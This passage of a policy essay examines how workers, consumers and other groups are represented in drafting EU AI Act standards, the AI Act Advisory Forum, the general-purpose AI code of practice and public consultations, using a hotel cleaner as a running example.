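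Preference data used to train AI models have a related weakness. The usual method ranks responses by something close to a Borda score, which favours broad acceptability over strong support, as Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*.

Tiers matter least when people in different groups care about the same things to a similar degree. Member organisations could avoid the loss by passing on their members' ratings instead of only the winning option. In the example with three unions, the umbrella organisation could then add up the points and choose explanations. However, ratings take more effort to collect than votes, and people who know that strong feelings count have a reason to exaggerate theirs.

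## Standards bodies: four organisations speaking for society on the EU AI Act

JTC 21, which writes the standards for the AI Act, uses several of these aggregation rules. Its working groups look for consensus, and national standards bodies each settle a position at home before voting on the text. The umbrella organisations that speak for workers, consumers and other groups at European level can take part in drafting but cannot vote.

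### How a technical text gains legal force

Since 1985, EU product laws have set "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, and the AI Act does the same. The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for AI standards in May 2023 and amended its request in 2025. The request covers the Act's duties for high-risk systems, including data quality, record-keeping, transparency, human oversight and accuracy. Software that scores workers, like the system in Mirela's hotel, is high-risk under the Act.

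When the two bodies finish a standard, the European Commission checks it against the law, then decides whether to give it legal effect by citing it in the Official Journal. Member states and the European Parliament can object later, and the Commission then decides whether to keep, restrict or withdraw the citation. The Commission described this process in a reply to the European Ombudsman on 12 February 2026. By then it had not cited any standard for the AI Act.

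Firms may show that they comply with the law without following a harmonised standard. But the European Ombudsman noted in *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* that following the standard can be the only practical way to show this. In 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that harmonised standards "form part of EU law", although private organisations write them.

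The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, also pointed out that writing AI standards involves broad discretionary choices as well as technical ones. An engineer can work out how to measure the error rate of a system that scores cleaners, but deciding how high that rate may be, and whether the vendor must check it separately for migrant workers, requires a judgement about whose losses count. Harmonised standards previously dealt mostly with product safety, and the AI Act is the first law to use them for fundamental rights.

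### Votes for national bodies, opinions for the rest

Each country's standards body, such as Austrian Standards in Mirela's case, runs a committee that follows JTC 21 and decides the national position. A European standard passes if at least 55% of the national bodies that vote are in favour and their countries have at least 65% of the voting countries' combined population. Under a 2022 amendment to the EU's standardisation regulation, only national bodies can make decisions on standards that the Commission has requested.

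The four Annex III organisations are named after an annex to the same 2012 regulation. They may propose work, join the technical discussion and comment on drafts. They may also submit a formal opinion for or against a text, but CEN and CENELEC do not count it as a vote.

To qualify, an organisation must be non-governmental and non-profit, and its statutes must include representing its group in European standardisation among its aims. The representative of small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) needs a mandate from non-profit SME organisations in at least two thirds of the member states, currently 18 of 27. The other three need a similar mandate from organisations in their own fields and must be independent of industry.

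This is a test of authorisation, in Pitkin's sense, based on how many countries an organisation covers rather than how many people. An organisation with a mandate from one tiny association in each of 18 countries could pass, while one with millions of supporters in ten countries would fail.

A group can seek influence through its European representative, through national committees, or both. The national route leads to a vote, but it has the weakness of all voting in tiers. Suppose unions hold 3 of the 15 seats on every national committee, and the other 12 members oppose what the unions want. Unions then have 20% of the seats across Europe and none of the votes. (National committees usually look for consensus, so a determined union might at least get its country to abstain.)

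In many countries unions and consumer groups may not have even three seats. ANEC, the consumer representative, complained in CEN-CENELEC's *ANEC’s position on the Revision of Regulation (EU) 1025/2012* that public-interest representation is still limited in many national committees. The best argument for having the European organisations is that they partly make up for this. Where nobody speaks for consumers in the national committee, an expert in Brussels is more use to them than the national vote, even though the expert cannot vote.

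### What the four do in JTC 21

The Commission's reply to the Ombudsman describes how active each organisation is and gives the average EU grant each one receives in a year.

| Organisation | Speaks for | Role in JTC 21 | Average yearly grant, all standardisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Business Standards (SBS) | SMEs | Convenes Working Group 2, on operational aspects | €1.65 million |
| ANEC | Consumers | Has experts in all working groups and runs a task force on AI and consumers | €1.37 million |
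| Environmental Coalition on Standards (ECOS) | The environment | Seems to monitor the work without much part in technical discussions | €833,000 |
| ETUC | Workers, under the heading of "social" interests | Leads the inclusiveness task group and is active in several working groups | €366,000 |

SBS has the most prominent position. It convenes the working group responsible for standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment, which are among the most important for the Act. A convenor is supposed to run meetings and seek agreement impartially, so the post gives SBS more control over the agenda and timing than over the content. SBS also differs from the other three because it represents businesses, some of which sell AI systems. A small vendor that wants short, cheap documentation may oppose ETUC when a union wants detailed logs.

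The task group that ETUC leads began in January 2023 as a joint initiative with SBS, and ANEC now co-chairs it. The group meets monthly, has published a newsletter on AI standards with about 500 subscribers, and has proposed ways to make JTC 21 more inclusive. This work is useful, but it concerns who takes part in the committee, and it takes time that experts could spend on the clauses on record-keeping or explanations.

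ECOS's role is understandably limited, because the requested standards deal with matters such as data quality and human oversight and barely address energy use. But if an environmental question arises in a working group, the main environmental representative may be absent.

The grants cover all of each organisation's EU-funded work on standards, on subjects such as machinery and toys as well as AI, so nobody can tell from them how much any of the four spends on JTC 21. SBS receives action grants for particular projects, while the others receive operating grants for their running costs.

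Together the four receive about €4.2 million a year. ETUC gets about 9% of that, less than one cent for each of the 45 million members it represents. At an illustrative €100,000 a year per expert, including travel and support, ETUC's grant would pay for fewer than four people to cover every subject on which Europe writes standards. ETUC can add its own money, and its member unions can send people through national committees.

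The Commission evaluated the regulation in 2025 and concluded that EU funding mostly offsets what participation costs these organisations. This does not show that the funding is sufficient, because an organisation that can afford only one expert has only one expert's costs, and a grant can cover those in full even if the work needs five.

### People who fit none of the four categories

The regulation's categories date from 2012, when harmonised standards were mainly about physical products. A faulty toaster affects consumers, the workers who make it and perhaps the environment. An AI system that screens job applicants or assesses asylum claims can harm people because of their race, age, disability or immigration status, and none of these characteristics has its own category.

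"Social interests" is broad enough to include them, but the organisation representing those interests is ETUC, whose constituency is workers. A migrant cleaner belongs to that constituency, though Strolovitch's findings suggest that problems specific to migrant cleaners would come low on ETUC's agenda. A child whose school uses software to grade essays does not belong to it, and neither does an asylum seeker who has no permission to work.

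Some organisations have joined JTC 21 anyway, and the Commission names three as active participants. Equinet is a European network of equality bodies, the public institutions that handle discrimination complaints in each country. 5Rights is a charity for children's rights in the digital world, and Algorithm Audit is a Dutch non-profit that examines algorithms for bias.

Organisations like these can join standards work in two main ways. They can ask a national standards body to appoint one of their experts, or a European organisation can apply for liaison status with a committee, which allows it to take part without a vote. The European Commission's *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) recommended the national route to anyone interested. The EU has paid for some outside experts through StandICT.eu, a programme that funds work on digital standards, and through separate grants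 for recruiting experts from societal organisations, universities and SMEs.

The four categories determine who gets regular funding, though they do not exclude other groups. ANEC can plan on having experts in every working group next year, while a children's charity must find new funding whenever a project grant ends. Access also depends on a group having an organisation to represent it. Children have 5Rights and people who face discrimination have Equinet, but neither the Commission's list nor the four categories include an organisation of migrants.

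It is also unclear whom the newcomers answer to. Equinet's members are public bodies with legal duties towards victims of discrimination, but the victims do not elect them. 5Rights has no mandate from children in two thirds of member states, and it is hard to imagine what such a mandate would look like. The better defence of both is the one Buth makes for environmental groups, that they act as trustees and bring expertise the committee would otherwise lack.

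### Two counts of one committee

In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, reported that it had identified 143 participants in JTC 21. Of these, 55% worked for companies or consultancies, 16% were academics and 9% came from civil society.

The task group on inclusiveness launched its own questionnaire on 14 March 2025. The Commission says the results show that civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents make up more than half of the committee's experts.

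| | Corporate Europe Observatory | Inclusiveness task group |
|---|---|---|
| Whom it counted | 143 participants it identified from outside | Experts, through a questionnaire |
| Companies and consultancies | 55% | Apparently under half |
| Civil society | 9% | Part of a combined majority |
| Academics | 16% | Part of a combined majority |
| Where the results are | Published | On a platform that requires a login |

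The counts use different samples and categories, so they do not necessarily contradict each other. The Commission said in January 2025 that JTC 21 had more than 200 registered experts, so Corporate Europe Observatory had missed at least 57. The 55% it found working for companies or consultancies amounts to about 79 people. If there were exactly 200 experts, the true share would be between 40%, if none of the missing experts worked for a company or consultancy, and 68%, if all of them did.

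The questionnaire may instead overstate the share of experts from outside industry, because people choose whether to answer and those who care about diversity may be more willing to do so. Suppose a committee has 110 experts from industry and 90 from elsewhere. If 40% of the first group and 60% of the second reply, people from outside industry will make up 55% of the answers, although they are 45% of the committee. The Commission's reply gives neither the number of responses nor a separate figure for civil society.

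The whole difference between the two counts could come from how they classify consultants. Corporate Europe Observatory grouped consultants with companies, since companies are often their clients. A self-employed consultant might well tick "independent" on a questionnaire. Of the 143 people in the first count, about 64 did not work for a company or consultancy. If all 64 fall under the questionnaire's four headings, those headings would have a majority if just eight consultants called themselves independent.

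The Commission's statements do not settle whether industry holds a majority on the committee. In January 2025 it acknowledged that industry still had the majority of participants, but thirteen months later it cited the questionnaire as evidence of the opposite. The committee's membership may have changed in between, but the Commission also told the Ombudsman that it has no official statistics and that the platform shows only which national body appointed each expert, not who employs them.

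Corporate Europe Observatory's count is the more informative of the two because it separates civil society from the other groups. A combined majority of charities, ministries, professors and freelancers does not share a single set of interests. A civil servant may want a standard that is easy to enforce and a professor may want one that is scientifically sound, but neither has a duty to speak for hotel cleaners. If the 9% is roughly right, about one participant in eleven came from an organisation whose role is to speak for people like them.

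A headcount also doesn't measure how much each person does. Ten volunteers who read the minutes may have less influence on a standard than one company engineer who writes its first draft.

### Why the Commission wants industry in the room

In its reply, the Commission defended the large industry presence, arguing that turning legal requirements into specifications takes "highly technical profiles and industry expertise". It added that companies are the main users of harmonised standards, which give them certainty about their legal duties.

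Both points are reasonable. People who have never built a scoring system are likely to write tests that nobody can carry out, and a standard that firms cannot follow protects no one. The argument is strongest for questions such as how to test whether a system copes with unusual data. It is weaker for deciding what risk to a worker is acceptable, because a vendor's engineer has no special authority on that question and may have an interest in the answer. The argument also supports having engineers on the committee more than it supports having any particular number of them.

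In 2023 the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, argued in *Inclusive AI governance* that standards bodies such as JTC 21 may themselves lack the knowledge to interpret human rights law. It proposed more civil society participation as a remedy and described the barriers to it. Participation takes a great deal of time, the process is obscure and complicated, and industry dominates it. Few civil society organisations represent people in enough countries to be eligible to take part directly at European level.

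The Commission's evaluation found similar problems among the organisations that already take part. They struggled with the length and cost of the process, the way standards bodies govern themselves and a lack of awareness and skills. They also thought that patchy participation at national level reduced their influence at European level. At a European Economic and Social Committee hearing in March 2026, summarised in the EESC's *Revision of the EU Standardisation Framework* (2026), the European Disability Forum described financial and accessibility barriers and said that access varied from one national body to another.

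### Confidential drafts

Confidentiality rules are another barrier, particularly for umbrella organisations. Under CEN and CENELEC rules, working documents "should not be made available outside the bodies cooperating" in their work. The code of conduct also limits what participants can reveal about who said what.

A company's expert can work fairly well under these rules, because she usually needs to ask only a few colleagues what the company wants. ETUC's expert represents unions in 41 countries. To find out whether a clause on explanations would help cleaners in Vienna, she would have to ask people who aren't involved in the committee's work, and she may not be free to show them the clause. She can describe it in general terms, but Mirela's request was lost earlier because somebody restated it in general terms.

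ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) has the same difficulty. It states that all ongoing projects are confidential and refers readers to their national standards body for details. The Commission gave Corporate Europe Observatory much the same advice. Someone who joins a national committee can read the drafts but must keep them confidential.

Every European standard goes through a public enquiry, in which anyone may comment on the draft through a national body. This is a safeguard, and it gives umbrella organisations a text they can send to all their members. But the enquiry comes after the drafters have agreed on the structure and most of the wording. A union that first sees a standard at this stage can still get a sentence changed but would have trouble getting a missing subject added.

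### The search for a clause that changed

The best evidence of whether ETUC or ANEC influenced a standard would be a sentence included because one of them asked for it, or one that they proposed and the committee rejected. Such sentences are hard to find for the AI Act because experts' contributions, minutes and the record of how a committee dealt with each comment are working documents. Once a standard is published, outsiders will be able to compare it with the enquiry draft and see what changed, but usually not whose comment led to the change.

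The absence of public examples is therefore weak evidence of how much the four organisations achieved, since they could have won dozens of amendments or none. The Commission replied that they attend, lead groups and take part in discussions, but it gave no instance of a change they achieved. An observer can check presence and voice, two of the three things Dovi distinguishes, but not what resulted from them.

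The closest thing to a traceable dispute concerns ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation. JTC 21 can adopt international standards, so the Commission assessed whether this one could meet the AI Act's requirement for a quality management system and concluded that it could not. The standard defines risk as risk to the organisation that uses it, while the Act covers risks to health, safety and fundamental rights.

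This difference matters a great deal to Mirela, because if the hotel's software wrongly cuts her shifts, the hotel risks perhaps a complaint or a fine, while she risks being unable to pay her rent. A system could manage the hotel's risk very well and ignore hers. But the Commission publicly attributes the rejection to its own assessment and not to any societal organisation, so the case shows that an official with legal authority can stop an unsuitable text, not that an umbrella organisation can.

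The Commission also reviewed all the draft AI standards in February 2025, with about a dozen officials taking part. It found problems mainly with the level of detail in the technical requirements, how the standards fitted together, and their structure and scope. These are mostly drafting faults and don't show whether the drafts neglected particular groups.

Europe often starts from international standards when writing its own. Corporate Europe Observatory has argued that small firms, academics and civil society are less well represented at ISO than in JTC 21, and the Commission accepts that Annex III organisations still find it hard to contribute to international standards. The Commission replies that some international texts may suit Europe anyway, because many European experts helped to write them. If JTC 21 adopts such a text, a committee with almost no one representing workers and consumers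 may already have made the important choices. These groups can still ask for changes, but they have to argue against a finished document that other countries already use.

### The complaint to the Ombudsman

Corporate Europe Observatory first questioned the Commission about JTC 21 in December 2024. In May 2025 it asked for the experts' affiliations and for the agendas and minutes of Working Group 2, which SBS convenes. The Commission replied in August that it did not hold these documents. By then Corporate Europe Observatory had complained to the Ombudsman, who opened an inquiry on 26 September 2025.

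The group wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. Under these rules, the Commission would publish the experts' affiliations, consultants would disclose their clients, and minutes and working documents would be public. The group also asked for a better balance of interests.

The Commission refused to apply the expert-group rules. It argued that they require experts to declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that sell AI systems and deprive the committee of their knowledge. This is a fair objection to one of the rules, but not to the main request, because publishing an engineer's employer would not exclude the engineer. The Commission's own expert groups also include members who openly represent an organisation or a shared interest, and the declaration is meant for people who sit in a personal capacity.

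The Commission gave other reasons against publishing preparatory documents. CEN and CENELEC are private organisations whose members sell standards, and the Commission thought that releasing the documents would harm their commercial interests. In January 2025 it had also mentioned the protection of personal data.

The two sides also read the case law differently. In the 2024 judgment, the Court found an overriding public interest in access to harmonised standards because they are part of EU law. Corporate Europe Observatory wanted the process of writing them to be equally open. The Commission answered that a standard has no legal effect until it is cited in the Official Journal, and that the ruling therefore does not apply to drafts or minutes. In April 2026, Anjinho observed that the Court had not taken a position on such documents (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European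 Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

The Commission's reading may be right in law, but it means that people gain a right to read the text only when they can no longer do much to change it.

Anjinho closed the case on 25 November 2026 and found no maladministration. In the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), she accepted that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep standards bodies accountable, reviewed the content of standards before approving them, and was working to improve civil society's participation. But she encouraged the Commission to use the means it has to make standards bodies more open, and added several suggestions.

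Two days later, her office published a news release, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (European Ombudsman, 2026). Corporate Europe Observatory lost on the formal question, although the headline alone might suggest that it had won. The Ombudsman's suggestions are in line with what it wanted, but she cannot force the Commission to follow them. Her finding concerns how the Commission behaved, so it does not settle whether JTC 21 represents workers, consumers or anyone else well.

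### What the proposed reform would change

The Commission had already started to revise the rules, mainly because standards take too long. The EU lists delays in standard-setting among the "Terrible Ten" barriers to the single market (EPRS, the European Parliament's research service, 2026). On 6 October, the Commission announced its proposal for a new regulation (The Brussels Times, *EU proposal aims to slash standard-setting time amid innovation pressures*, 2026).

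The Commission expects the average standard to take four years instead of six, according to EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026). It would set clearer deadlines and could let other standards organisations contribute when the need is urgent or highly specialised. It could also make more use of technical specifications from outside the European system and of "common specifications", rules it adopts itself as a fallback.

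European and national standards bodies would have stronger duties to ensure that SMEs, civil society, academics and public authorities can participate effectively. There would also be new transparency and accountability requirements, and standards that support EU law would be free to access. The duties on national bodies, if they work, could matter more than anything done in Brussels, because national bodies hold the votes.

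Faster standard-setting could help or hurt umbrella organisations. A process that is a third shorter is easier to follow to the end, and the length of the work is one of their main complaints. But an umbrella organisation needs time to consult its members, while a company can decide in an afternoon. ANEC has warned that faster procedures must not weaken inclusiveness or transparency. The four could also lose their role if work moves to other standards organisations that don't apply the same participation rules.

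SBS and two other business organisations that speak for small firms, SMEunited and the European Builders Confederation, welcomed the proposal for keeping the framework for participation broadly the same. They were worried, according to EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), that it seems to confine SME representatives to standards that the Commission has requested. This limit would change little for the AI Act, since its harmonised standards all come from a request, but it would matter for voluntary and international AI standards, which JTC 21 may later adopt.

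Free access to standards means less income from selling them, and the three organisations also fear that spending on SME experts will be cut to make up the difference. The reform's two aims could then conflict, because more people could read the finished standards but fewer could help write them. The organisations repeated their call for stronger SME representation on 3 December 2026, in SBS's *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026).

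Others want more than the present framework offers. ECOS (2025) asked during the consultation for civil society to participate equally with other stakeholders. In *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, Adach (2026), who works for the open-source campaign group OpenForum Europe, expects the proposal to benefit open-source communities significantly. The four categories do not obviously cover these communities either, since many of their developers are neither employees nor small firms.

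If the framework stays broadly the same, equality groups, children's charities and migrants' organisations would still have to find their own funding and arrange their own access to standards work. The European Parliament and the member states' governments must now examine the proposal and can change it. The AI standards that JTC 21 is already writing may be finished before any new rules apply.

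## Advisory seats, drafting groups and open consultations

Outside standards committees, the Commission collects views on AI by giving organisations seats on an advisory body, asking them to comment on texts that independent experts write, and publishing questions that anyone may answer. A consultation can include thousands of people, compared with perhaps 200 members on an advisory body, but each person gets far less attention.

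### Who got a seat on the Advisory Forum

Under the AI Act, the Commission must balance commercial and non-commercial interests when it fills the Advisory Forum, and must balance the commercial members between SMEs and larger firms (European Commission, *Article 67*). The Act has no similar rule for dividing the non-commercial seats. It requires a "balanced selection" that includes civil society and academia, but doesn't specify how to weigh one against the other, or a union against a patients' group.

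Members also need "recognised expertise in the field of AI". This is sensible for a body that gives technical advice, but it favours organisations that can afford an AI specialist. A hotel workers' union may know a great deal about how scoring software affects shifts but have nobody an official would recognise as an AI expert.

Applications were open from 17 July to 14 September 2025, according to CADE's *European Commission ppens applications for AI Act Advisory Forum* (2025). Most of those 59 days fell in the summer holidays. The Commission then took 260 days to announce the members. The protest letter of 29 April 2026, published by ECNL, came towards the end of this wait. Its signatories argued that without a Forum, much of the discussion about applying the Act took place between the AI Office and the AI Board, so outsiders needed contacts and a base near Brussels to contribute. Many also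 had uncertain funding and could not plan staff time without dates.

The Commission announced the Forum's members on 1 June, and the Forum first met on 19 June. ECNL points out that this was too late for it to advise on guidelines about prohibited and high-risk systems or on the "AI Omnibus", a package of changes to the Act itself. *The Advisory Forum* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2026) explains that the Commission must also consult the Forum when it prepares requests for standards. But the Commission had already amended its main request for AI standards in 2025, before the Forum first met.

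The Commission received more than 700 applications for 174 places and turned away at least three in four. ECNL counts 36 members (21%) that represent registered non-profits, and describes them as the groups focused on rights and the public interest. That may slightly overcount public-interest groups, since many trade associations are also non-profits, but it leaves out professors, who are usually non-commercial. If the Forum were split evenly between commercial and non-commercial members, 87 would be non-commercial, and at least 51 of those would not represent registered non-profits.

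Some members are hard to categorise. One is an engineering professor at Politecnico di Milano, which announced his appointment in *Nicola Gatti appointed to the AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026). Another represents TECNALIA (2026), a Spanish applied research centre that does much of its work with companies. EcoVadis (2026), which rates firms on sustainability, is clearly commercial but has little in common with a company that trains large models.

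Only one member is a Roma organisation, the umbrella group ERGO Network. Its paper *Roma voices enter EU AI governance* (2026) describes how it hopes to bring in the views of its members across Europe, where Roma face discrimination in employment, policing and public services. The appointment shows that the expertise requirement doesn't exclude small organisations that work with disadvantaged people. But one person, who is also the network's communications and campaigns manager, has to speak for several million people in very different countries.

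### Two co-chairs for 174 members

At its second meeting, on 16 November 2026, the Forum elected two co-chairs, Laura Lázaro Cabrera of the digital rights organisation CDT Europe and Catarina Santos Nunes of the Portuguese analytics company Starkdata. The European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting* describes Lázaro Cabrera as "representing the non-commercial views of the Forum" and Santos Nunes as representing the commercial views.

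Non-commercial groups don't share a single view of AI that anyone could represent. Child protection charities and digital rights groups have spent years on opposite sides of an EU proposal to make messaging services scan for images of child abuse. Patients' groups may want hospitals to adopt diagnostic software quickly, while unions want staff to have a say first. Commercial members disagree just as much. Publishers want developers to pay for the text they use to train AI, which developers mostly oppose.

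The division can also hide agreement between commercial and non-commercial groups. A small firm that buys a hiring tool and a union whose members apply for jobs through it might both want better documentation from the developer. If the Forum's advice reports one commercial view and one non-commercial view, it may leave out this shared demand.

Under Article 67, the Forum elects both co-chairs from among its members, and the article does not limit commercial members to voting for the commercial co-chair. Unless the Forum's own rules do, commercial members voting together with a few allies could also choose the co-chair who speaks for everyone else. There is no sign that this happened in November, and Lázaro Cabrera is unlikely to have been industry's candidate, since her employer had signed the protest letter in April.

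It's difficult for the Forum's 174 members to discuss a subject together. If everyone spoke in a two-hour plenary discussion, each member would have 41 seconds. The Forum therefore splits up, and in November its members joined breakout groups on either AI companions or AI agents, subjects the AI Office had proposed. Under Article 67 the Forum prepares opinions when the Commission or the AI Board requests them, so members who care most about another subject depend on one of those bodies to ask about it.

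The choice of AI companions helps the unorganised users of these chatbots, because it gives other members a reason to think about them. But a children's charity and a consumer group might not portray adult users in a way those users recognise.

The balance that the Act requires on the Advisory Forum doesn't extend to other groups the Commission consults. In March 2026 the Commission invited applications for a separate forum on "frontier" AI, to be made up of European developers, investors, industrial companies and researchers, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants to bring together experts in “frontier AI”* (2026).

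### How a member can record dissent

The Forum also adopted its rules of procedure in November. In its account of the meeting, the Commission says the rules cover decision-making, but not whether the Forum votes or how it treats members who disagree. The best available guide is the Commission's standard rules for its expert groups, since the Forum appears in the same public register. The Forum may have chosen differently, because the Act lets it write its own rules.

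Under the templates in the European Commission's *Annexes to the Commission Decision of 30.5.2016 establishing horizontal rules* (2016), a group adopts its opinions by consensus. An optional clause allows a vote by simple majority, and members who vote against may then attach a document giving their reasons. The Commission included this clause in its call for members of an earlier AI expert group, and also let members who abstained attach their reasons (*Call for applications for the selection of members*, 2018).

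Members who disagree with an opinion have the right to attach their reasons only if there was a vote. Suppose the Forum's 36 non-profits all opposed an opinion that the other 138 members supported. They would lose a vote heavily but could publish their reasons alongside the result. They would have no such right if a chair instead declared a consensus because nobody had objected strongly enough. A minority on a body like this may therefore be better off insisting on a vote, even if it will lose.

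Members seldom use the right. When the European Ombudsman (2017) asked, the Commission knew of dissenting opinions in only three of about 800 expert groups. It explained that groups usually resolve their differences over time and prefer consensus because it gives their advice more authority. This could well be true of many technical groups. Three is still very few, even though the rules were barely a year old and the Commission might not have heard of every case.

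A member who gives way may still object after a difference is resolved, as one did in the earlier AI expert group. The group grew to 52 members and published ethics guidelines in 2019. One member, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had helped to draft a list of "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow, such as lethal autonomous weapons. He complained in a newspaper that the group had softened these into "critical concerns", and he thought industry had far too much weight in it. Someone who read only the guidelines would see a list of concerns and might assume that nobody had asked for more.

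Minutes can preserve some of this. Under the Commission's guidance, they should let readers understand the positions participants took. The European Ombudsman's *Decision on how the European Commission applies the rules governing expert groups* (2025) identifies one group advising on overseas investment whose minutes described the discussion only in general terms and left out individual members' positions. It also reports that the Commission does not tell expert groups what it did with their advice. An umbrella organisation that spends two years on such a body may therefore have little evidence to show its members of what it argued or achieved.

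### The code of practice for general-purpose AI

The Commission used a more open procedure for its code of practice on general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, which can do many different tasks. The AI Act puts duties on the developers of these models, with extra duties for the most advanced ones, and the code explains how to comply. Signing the code is voluntary.

Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening plenary on 30 September 2024, including model developers, firms that build products on the models, copyright holders, academics and civil society organisations. The AI Office set up four working groups, which covered transparency and copyright, assessing serious risks, technical measures against those risks, and how companies should manage them internally. It appointed independent experts as chairs, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the former MEP Marietje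 Schaake.

The chairs and vice-chairs wrote the text, and everyone else commented on it. They published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025, and a final version on 10 July 2025, about two months after the legal deadline. The participants did not have to reach a consensus, so no single participant could veto a sentence. This kept the text from being limited to what everyone could accept, but it gave the chairs a great deal of discretion. They could keep a clause that 300 participants objected to, and no vote would record the objections.

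Model developers had their own workshops with the chairs, in addition to the plenary and the working groups. The Commission justified this by saying that the code was mainly addressed to developers, who would have to carry it out. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group that also campaigns on lobbying, argued in April 2025 that this gave developers privileged access, and that civil society had much less opportunity to talk to the people drafting the code.

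Both accounts may be right. The chairs needed to know which tests a developer can run, and that is hard to learn in a working group of hundreds of people. But a company in a small workshop can also explain why it dislikes a measure, answer the chairs' follow-up questions and suggest another wording, while a charity with a couple of minutes in a large online meeting can only explain its objection.

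The developers' greatest advantage was that the code was voluntary. It would have been an embarrassment if few of them had signed, so the chairs had to consider what developers would accept. Meta said in February 2025 that it could not sign the code as it then stood, and in July it refused to sign the final version. Civil society groups could not apply the same pressure because the code was not theirs to sign. Reporters Without Borders, which defends press freedom, walked out in March 2025 because it thought the draft did too little to protect reliable information, and the drafting continued without it.

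Signing also gives companies continued access through membership of a taskforce, which has met at least four times, according to the European Commission. The Advisory Forum has met twice.

### What happened to discrimination in the drafts

The chairs published each draft, so outsiders can follow a dispute from one draft to the next. JTC 21's confidentiality rules prevent this for its own drafts. One dispute was over whether large-scale discrimination, for example by a model that many employers use to assess job applicants, belonged among the "systemic risks" that developers of the most advanced models must assess.

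| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | One of six named systemic risks |
| December 2024 | Still on the main list |
| March 2025 | On a second list of risks for developers to consider |
| July 2025 | Not one of the four named risks, but developers must consider fundamental rights when they look for others |

The four risks that remained were chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, loss of human control, cyberattacks, and harmful manipulation.

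CDT Europe, Lázaro Cabrera's organisation, was among the critics who objected that the March draft made assessing most threats to fundamental rights optional. Several MEPs who had negotiated the AI Act also wrote to the Commission, arguing that a code of practice should not narrow what legislators had agreed. The chairs presented the draft as a more streamlined text that responded to participants' feedback.

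The Act gives some support to both sides. It defines a systemic risk as one specific to the "high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. Helping someone make a biological weapon fits this well, because weaker models can't do it. Discrimination fits less well, because a crude program that sorts CVs can discriminate too. But the definition also expressly covers serious effects on fundamental rights, which can include discrimination.

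The final version partly restores what the critics had lost. A developer must consider threats to fundamental rights but can decide whether a particular one is systemic, whereas it must treat the risk of cyberattacks as systemic. People who face discrimination still have some protection from the Act's separate rules for high-risk systems, which include software that screens applicants. But a developer has less reason to look for bias in the underlying model before hundreds of other firms build on it.

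The drafts show what changed but not who persuaded the chairs to change it. Developers had an obvious interest in a shorter list, and so did researchers who worried mainly about catastrophic risks and wanted companies to concentrate on those. Equality organisations were probably a small share of the participants. On this question, an umbrella organisation could not make up for that by citing the number of people it spoke for, because the chairs did not decide it by headcount.

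### Consultations open to everyone

An open consultation has no membership. In November 2026, for example, the Commission invited comments on a template for the fundamental rights impact assessments that some users of high-risk AI systems must carry out from December 2027. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the consultation is open until 15 January 2027.

In principle, Mirela could respond to this consultation herself. But the duty to carry out an assessment mainly covers public bodies and firms that provide public services, so a private hotel would usually be exempt. The consultation is about the form an assessment should take, not who must do one. If she argued that hotels should have to do them, an official could reasonably file her comment as out of scope.

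The largest European example is the Commission's 2020 consultation on its plans for regulating AI, which drew 1,215 responses.

| Respondents | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Individual citizens | 406 | 33% |
| Companies and business associations | 352 | 29% |
| Academic and research institutions | 152 | 13% |
| Non-governmental organisations | 129 | 11% |
| Public authorities | 73 | 6% |
| Others | 72 | 6% |
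| Trade unions | 22 | 2% |
| Consumer organisations | 9 | 1% |

The Commission summarised the answers to its multiple-choice questions as percentages. It reported that 42% of respondents wanted new legislation, 33% thought existing laws might need adapting, and only 3% considered current law sufficient. In percentages like these, a union confederation with millions of members counts the same as one citizen. If all 22 unions had changed their answers, each percentage would have moved by less than two points.

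Giving larger organisations more weight might count the same people several times when an umbrella organisation and its members both respond. A national union, its European federation and ETUC can all respond on behalf of the same worker. The Commission's percentages are best read as a description of who responded rather than of European opinion.

Organisations also coordinate their responses to consultations. In June 2026, O'Riordan wrote to an open-source working group hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, promising members a draft guide for responding to the Commission's consultation on high-risk AI. Guides like this help small groups take part when they otherwise could not, but they also make it hard to tell whether similar responses were reached independently.

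The percentages cover only what the questionnaire asked about. Many respondents also attached position papers, where WISERD's researchers found the proposals and complaints, which tick-box answers would not have revealed.

A government that invites comments may have no duty to answer them. In February 2025 the White House asked the public what should go into its AI Action Plan. It received 10,068 comments, many of them from individuals, including artists and writers who objected to companies training models on their work. It published the comments in April and released the plan in July. American agencies have to respond to significant comments when they make binding regulations, but this was only a request for information, so the White House did not have to explain its decisions to the people who commented.

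Readers need some way to sort 10,000 submissions. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, collected recommendations from them in a searchable database, which made the material far easier to use. But sorting by recommendation favours people who know how to write one. A trade association's proposed amendment to a named programme is easy to enter, but when an illustrator describes losing half her clients, someone has to decide what policy, if any, this evidence of harm supports.

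The Ombudsman's 2025 decision notes that the European Commission publishes a response to comments after stakeholder consultations, but not after receiving expert advice. This gives consultations one advantage over seats on expert groups, because an umbrella organisation has a response to send back to its members. These responses usually deal with groups of comments, though, so an unusual request can still go unanswered.

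### Broad categories at the United Nations

The United Nations has to cover far more people, so it relies on broader categories. At the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, governments recognised nine "Major Groups" that should take part in decisions on sustainable development: women, children and youth, Indigenous peoples, non-governmental organisations, local authorities, workers and trade unions, business and industry, scientists, and farmers.

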